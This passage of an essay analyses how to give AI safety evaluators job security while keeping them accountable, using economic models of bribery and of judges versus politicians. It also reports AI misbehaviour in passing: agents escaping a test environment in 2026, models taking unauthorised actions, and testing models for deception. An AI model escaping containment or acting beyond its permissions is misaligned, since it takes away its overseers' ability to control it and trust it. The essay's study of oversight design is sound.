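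Signing probably took little courage. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and that their language was careful and slightly vague. OpenAI's role in the wording also makes signatures a poor measure of fear among its employees. If fewer of them signed a later petition, the reason could simply be that management hadn't helped write it.

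Some signatories went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with AI development. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But both were describing the whole industry, not disclosing a problem with a particular OpenAI model.

Managers can easily tolerate warnings like these. A general warning doesn't delay a particular product, and it may help bring about rules that bind competitors too. It is also hard to prove or refute, and VandeHei and Allen call the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". But an employee who reveals that next month's model failed a test last week could delay the release, and others can check her claim.

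Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was more specific because it concerned his own employer. But Anthropic had already called for a global mechanism to pause AI development, so he wasn't contradicting its public position.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had dealt with more specific matters, such as METR's investigation, but OpenAI denies dismissing them for that reason. One disputed case doesn't show that managers punish specific findings more than general warnings. A better comparison would follow employees of the same company who raised both kinds of concern, but findings about unreleased models are usually confidential.

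The size of the danger may matter as much as management's attitude. According to Slashdot, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly lose all his shares if that raised the odds of surviving AI by 1%. If an overseer with $5 million in shares would make the same trade for one percentage point, she values each point at $5 million or more. At that rate, a 0.16% chance of preventing extinction would be enough to justify speaking up at an expected cost of $800,000.

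The same overseer might value correcting a colleague's careless test at only $50,000, too little to justify even a tenth of that risk. Security is probably most necessary for routine reports of problems like this, and public statements are almost no evidence of whether people are making those reports.

### What security cannot supply

Yoshua Bengio helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind today's AI. As a professor at the University of Montreal, he had much better job security than people at AI companies usually do. Yet Bengio (2026), in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writes that he spent years minimising his colleagues' warnings. He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he fell into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late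 2022.

Bengio may be judging his earlier self too harshly. ChatGPT gave him new evidence that AI had advanced further than he had assumed, which was a good reason to worry more. He was also a scientist rather than an official overseer. But if he is right about his motives, more money or a safer job would have made no difference.

AI overseers could have the same problem. Someone who has spent five years developing a way to test models for deception will be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. Even if she gave up all her shares, she might still overlook its faults. A second evaluator who uses a different method, and whose reputation doesn't depend on the first, would be more likely to notice them.

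Even an unbiased, protected overseer can report only what she can see. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents, which would give outsiders evidence to judge before a disaster.

She also needs an audience. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, recalls that people had warned about AI for years with little attention from outside their own community. He thinks Coxon's warning spread so far because earlier events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, had made the public more receptive. If so, an equally candid warning in January might have achieved almost nothing. Oversight shouldn't depend on whether the public happens to be receptive. A company could, for example, require its board to answer every serious safety concern in writing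 within two weeks.

### The case for keeping overseers accountable

An evaluator who approves a dangerous model out of carelessness does as much harm as one who approves it out of fear. An evaluator whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to be careful.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, studied the similar problem of how to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. One of their solutions is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and monitor them, so that those who cheat risk losing a valuable job.

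Let *E* be the extra pay, *b* the bribe and *c* the chance of getting caught. An honest inspector keeps *E*. One who takes the bribe ends up with *E* + *b* if nobody catches her and loses both if someone does. Honesty is at least as profitable if

*E* ≥ *b* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If an overseer has a 20% chance of getting caught, deterring a $100,000 bribe takes $400,000 in extra pay. At a 50% chance, $100,000 is enough, but at 5% the government needs to pay $1.9 million. Checking an overseer's work more often can therefore greatly reduce the extra pay needed.

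The government doesn't have to pay this premium every year. Becker and Stigler argue that if the inspector will receive it in her last year, the fear of losing it also discourages her from cheating earlier. Because the job is then worth more than other jobs, the government can recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee.

An AI evaluator's employer could put part of her pay into a trust instead of charging her a fee. She would receive the money when she leaves, unless an independent panel finds that she falsified or hid results.

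This resembles unvested shares, except that the employer in Becker and Stigler's model wants the inspector to be honest. An AI company may prefer a favourable report, in which case letting it decide on forfeiture would reward obedience.

The scheme also depends on somebody noticing the misconduct. An evaluator with biased judgment takes no bribe and leaves little evidence, so the threat of forfeiture would hardly affect her. Becker and Stigler's other solution is to let enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim. *The Private Enforcement of Law* argues that such private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer areas than they believed. For AI evaluators, sharing compensation has the same drawback as whistleblower rewards, because a prevented disaster leaves nothing to claim.

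### When officials should be hard to remove

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public benefits from being able to remove an official. In their model, someone has to make two decisions, one after the other. Each has a popular option, which voters think is probably right. An official knows which option is right for the public, but she may not share the public's interests, and voters can't tell whether she does. She cares about making the decision she prefers and about staying in office.

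In Maskin and Tirole's model, an unaccountable official, called a judge, makes both decisions and follows her own preference. An accountable one, called a politician, faces re-election after the first decision. If she values staying in office more than getting her way on that decision, she panders by choosing the popular option even when she knows it is wrong. Voters then learn nothing about her, because every official in her position would choose the same thing. If she cares more about the decision, she follows her own view, and voters can use her choice to guess whether she shares their interests.

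Suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the public's interests. These percentages are invented, but the results follow from Maskin and Tirole's formulas:

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two, on average |
|---|---|
| Voters themselves | 1.20 |
| A secure official | 1.60 |
| An accountable official who panders | 1.40 |
| An accountable official who follows her own view | 1.63 |
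| An accountable official, if voters are likely enough to learn quickly whether she was right | 1.80 |

Accountability works best in the case shown in the last row. An official who expects voters to learn before the election whether she was right will make the right first decision, even if she would have preferred another. When feedback is slow, accountability helps very little if officials follow their own views and does much more harm if they pander.

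Officials also have to be willing to investigate. Maskin and Tirole show that an accountable official has less reason to gather information, because she might lose her job for acting on it. Finding out what the public wants is usually easier. An AI evaluator who already knows which answer her managers want may similarly decide not to run an expensive test that could contradict it.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that security is most desirable when the public knows little about the right decision, information is hard to get and feedback is slow. They also favour it when the majority is very likely to seriously harm a minority.

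The first three conditions fit many judgments about AI risk. Few outsiders can tell whether a model is deceptive, and testing for deception takes time and skill. A judgment that a model will stay under human control could look correct for years before it proved disastrously wrong. But some feedback comes quickly. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026, and the public knew about it by 21 July. People who certify that a test environment is secure can reasonably be held accountable for the result.

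The model also assumes that the people who can remove an official are the people whose interests she should serve. This isn't true of safety staff whom an AI company can dismiss. If the company removes everyone who disagrees with it, it may remove the very people who share the public's interests. Maskin and Tirole's case for accountability therefore supports making overseers answer to a public body much more than it supports letting the company dismiss them freely.

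They conclude that the most important decisions should go to elected officials, who may care so much about being remembered for a great decision that they stop worrying about re-election. This seems to count against giving AI overseers secure jobs, since whether to release a potentially catastrophic model could be one of those decisions.

But Maskin and Tirole treat officials who only monitor others as a separate case. They ask why watchdogs such as the US General Accounting Office, which assesses government spending, are usually unaccountable. Their tentative answer is that a watchdog who needed to please voters would pander too. They also think secure officials should have less discretion than accountable ones. For AI, this suggests giving security to the people who test models and publish findings, and leaving the release decision to someone the public can remove. The testers' reports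 would also make it easier to judge that person's decisions.

All of this depends on who gets the secure job. If most evaluators came from AI companies and shared their outlook, perhaps only 55% would share the public's interests. A secure official would then make 1.1 right decisions out of two on average, fewer than the voters would make themselves, and nobody could replace her.

### Whether overseers should leave

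Overseers who can't get security at an AI company could go elsewhere. Bengio urges employees who put safety first to leave. He argues that safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake in this advice, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

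Leaving makes it easier to speak, but the speaker's knowledge soon goes out of date. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and then argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He can still make that argument from outside, but without access to OpenAI's next model he can't check whether its safety report leaves something out.

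If the most candid people leave first, those who remain will be less candid on average. Suppose a safety team of ten includes four people who would report a problem whatever the consequences for themselves, and that two randomly chosen members see each problem. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the two will report it. If three of the four leave and nobody replaces them, the chance falls to 29%.

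Bengio could reply that reports don't help if executives ignore them. The evidence is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to rising concern. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. After Coxon's resignation, Altman and Elon Musk agreed to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies. It is hard to say how much of this was due to people who stayed, people who left, or the incidents themselves.

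Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Coxon and Hubinger as reaching opposite conclusions about whether the race justified staying. They also had different jobs. Coxon trained models, so his departure removed someone who was making them more capable, whereas an overseer's departure removes someone who might have found a fault in them. Bengio's advice therefore applies more strongly to people who build models than to those who test them. An overseer should probably stay while she has real access and somebody acts on her reports, and consider leaving once her managers have repeatedly ignored serious findings. Moving to an outside evaluator, as Benton did, preserves some of her influence, but only if developers give her new employer access.

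### Designs that combine security with accountability

An employer or a legislature can protect overseers without making them impossible to remove or correct. The main ways of doing this differ in what they protect and how they deal with poor work.

| Design | What the overseer gains | What keeps her accountable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long term that nobody can renew | She needn't please whoever would reappoint her | The term ends | She may want a job at a developer afterwards |
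| Removal only for cause | Her employer can't dismiss her merely for disagreeing | Proven misconduct or incompetence can still cost her the job | Disputes are slow, and incompetence is hard to prove |
| Back-checks | Evidence that supports an unwelcome finding | A second team looks for omissions and mistakes | Both teams may make the same mistake |
| Pay for accuracy | A reward for being right, even when the news is bad | Inaccurate work earns less | Someone has to know the right answer |
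| Guaranteed severance | Income if she loses her job | Her employer can still dismiss her | A company can pay to get rid of a critic |

Severance would be cheap for the companies. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, two years' pay comes to nearly $2.6 million, more than enough to replace the hypothetical overseer's $2 million in unvested shares. If a company of Anthropic's size dismissed five safety researchers a year, it would owe them about $13 million, or 0.2% of what it spends on staff. It should pay them whether or not they had reported a problem, to avoid encouraging unfounded claims, and should not require a promise of silence in return.

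But severance protects an evaluator financially without keeping her in her post. A company that expects to earn billions from a model might pay $2.6 million to remove an evaluator who objects to it. The few people who sign off on releases therefore also need protection against removal without cause and a right to take their findings to the board before they leave.

Long terms make it more likely that several decisions go wrong together. In the example above, a secure official who makes both decisions has a 20% chance of getting both wrong, because her interests may differ from the public's throughout her term. If a second official makes the second decision, the chance falls to 4%. Maskin and Tirole note that this favours shorter terms when people dislike risk, while the need to train newcomers favours longer ones. Both considerations matter in AI, where mistakes could be catastrophic and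 a company's systems take months to understand. An oversight body could appoint two lead evaluators with overlapping four-year terms, so that one always knows the systems and neither judges alone.

Paying evaluators for accurate predictions would work only when the outcomes are soon known. An evaluator could estimate the chance that outsiders will get past a model's safeguards within three months of its release, and earn more if her estimates prove reliable over many models. Her estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened could not be checked this way. A large bonus might even draw her attention away from the worst risks towards those that affect her pay, so the bonus should remain a small part of her income.

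Back-checks, like those in Gujarat, are useful for a wider range of work, because they can reveal omissions even when nobody knows the right answer. They can also protect a competent evaluator whom managers accuse of exaggerating. But the second team needs the same access as the first, and a developer that has just received an alarming report has little reason to grant it.
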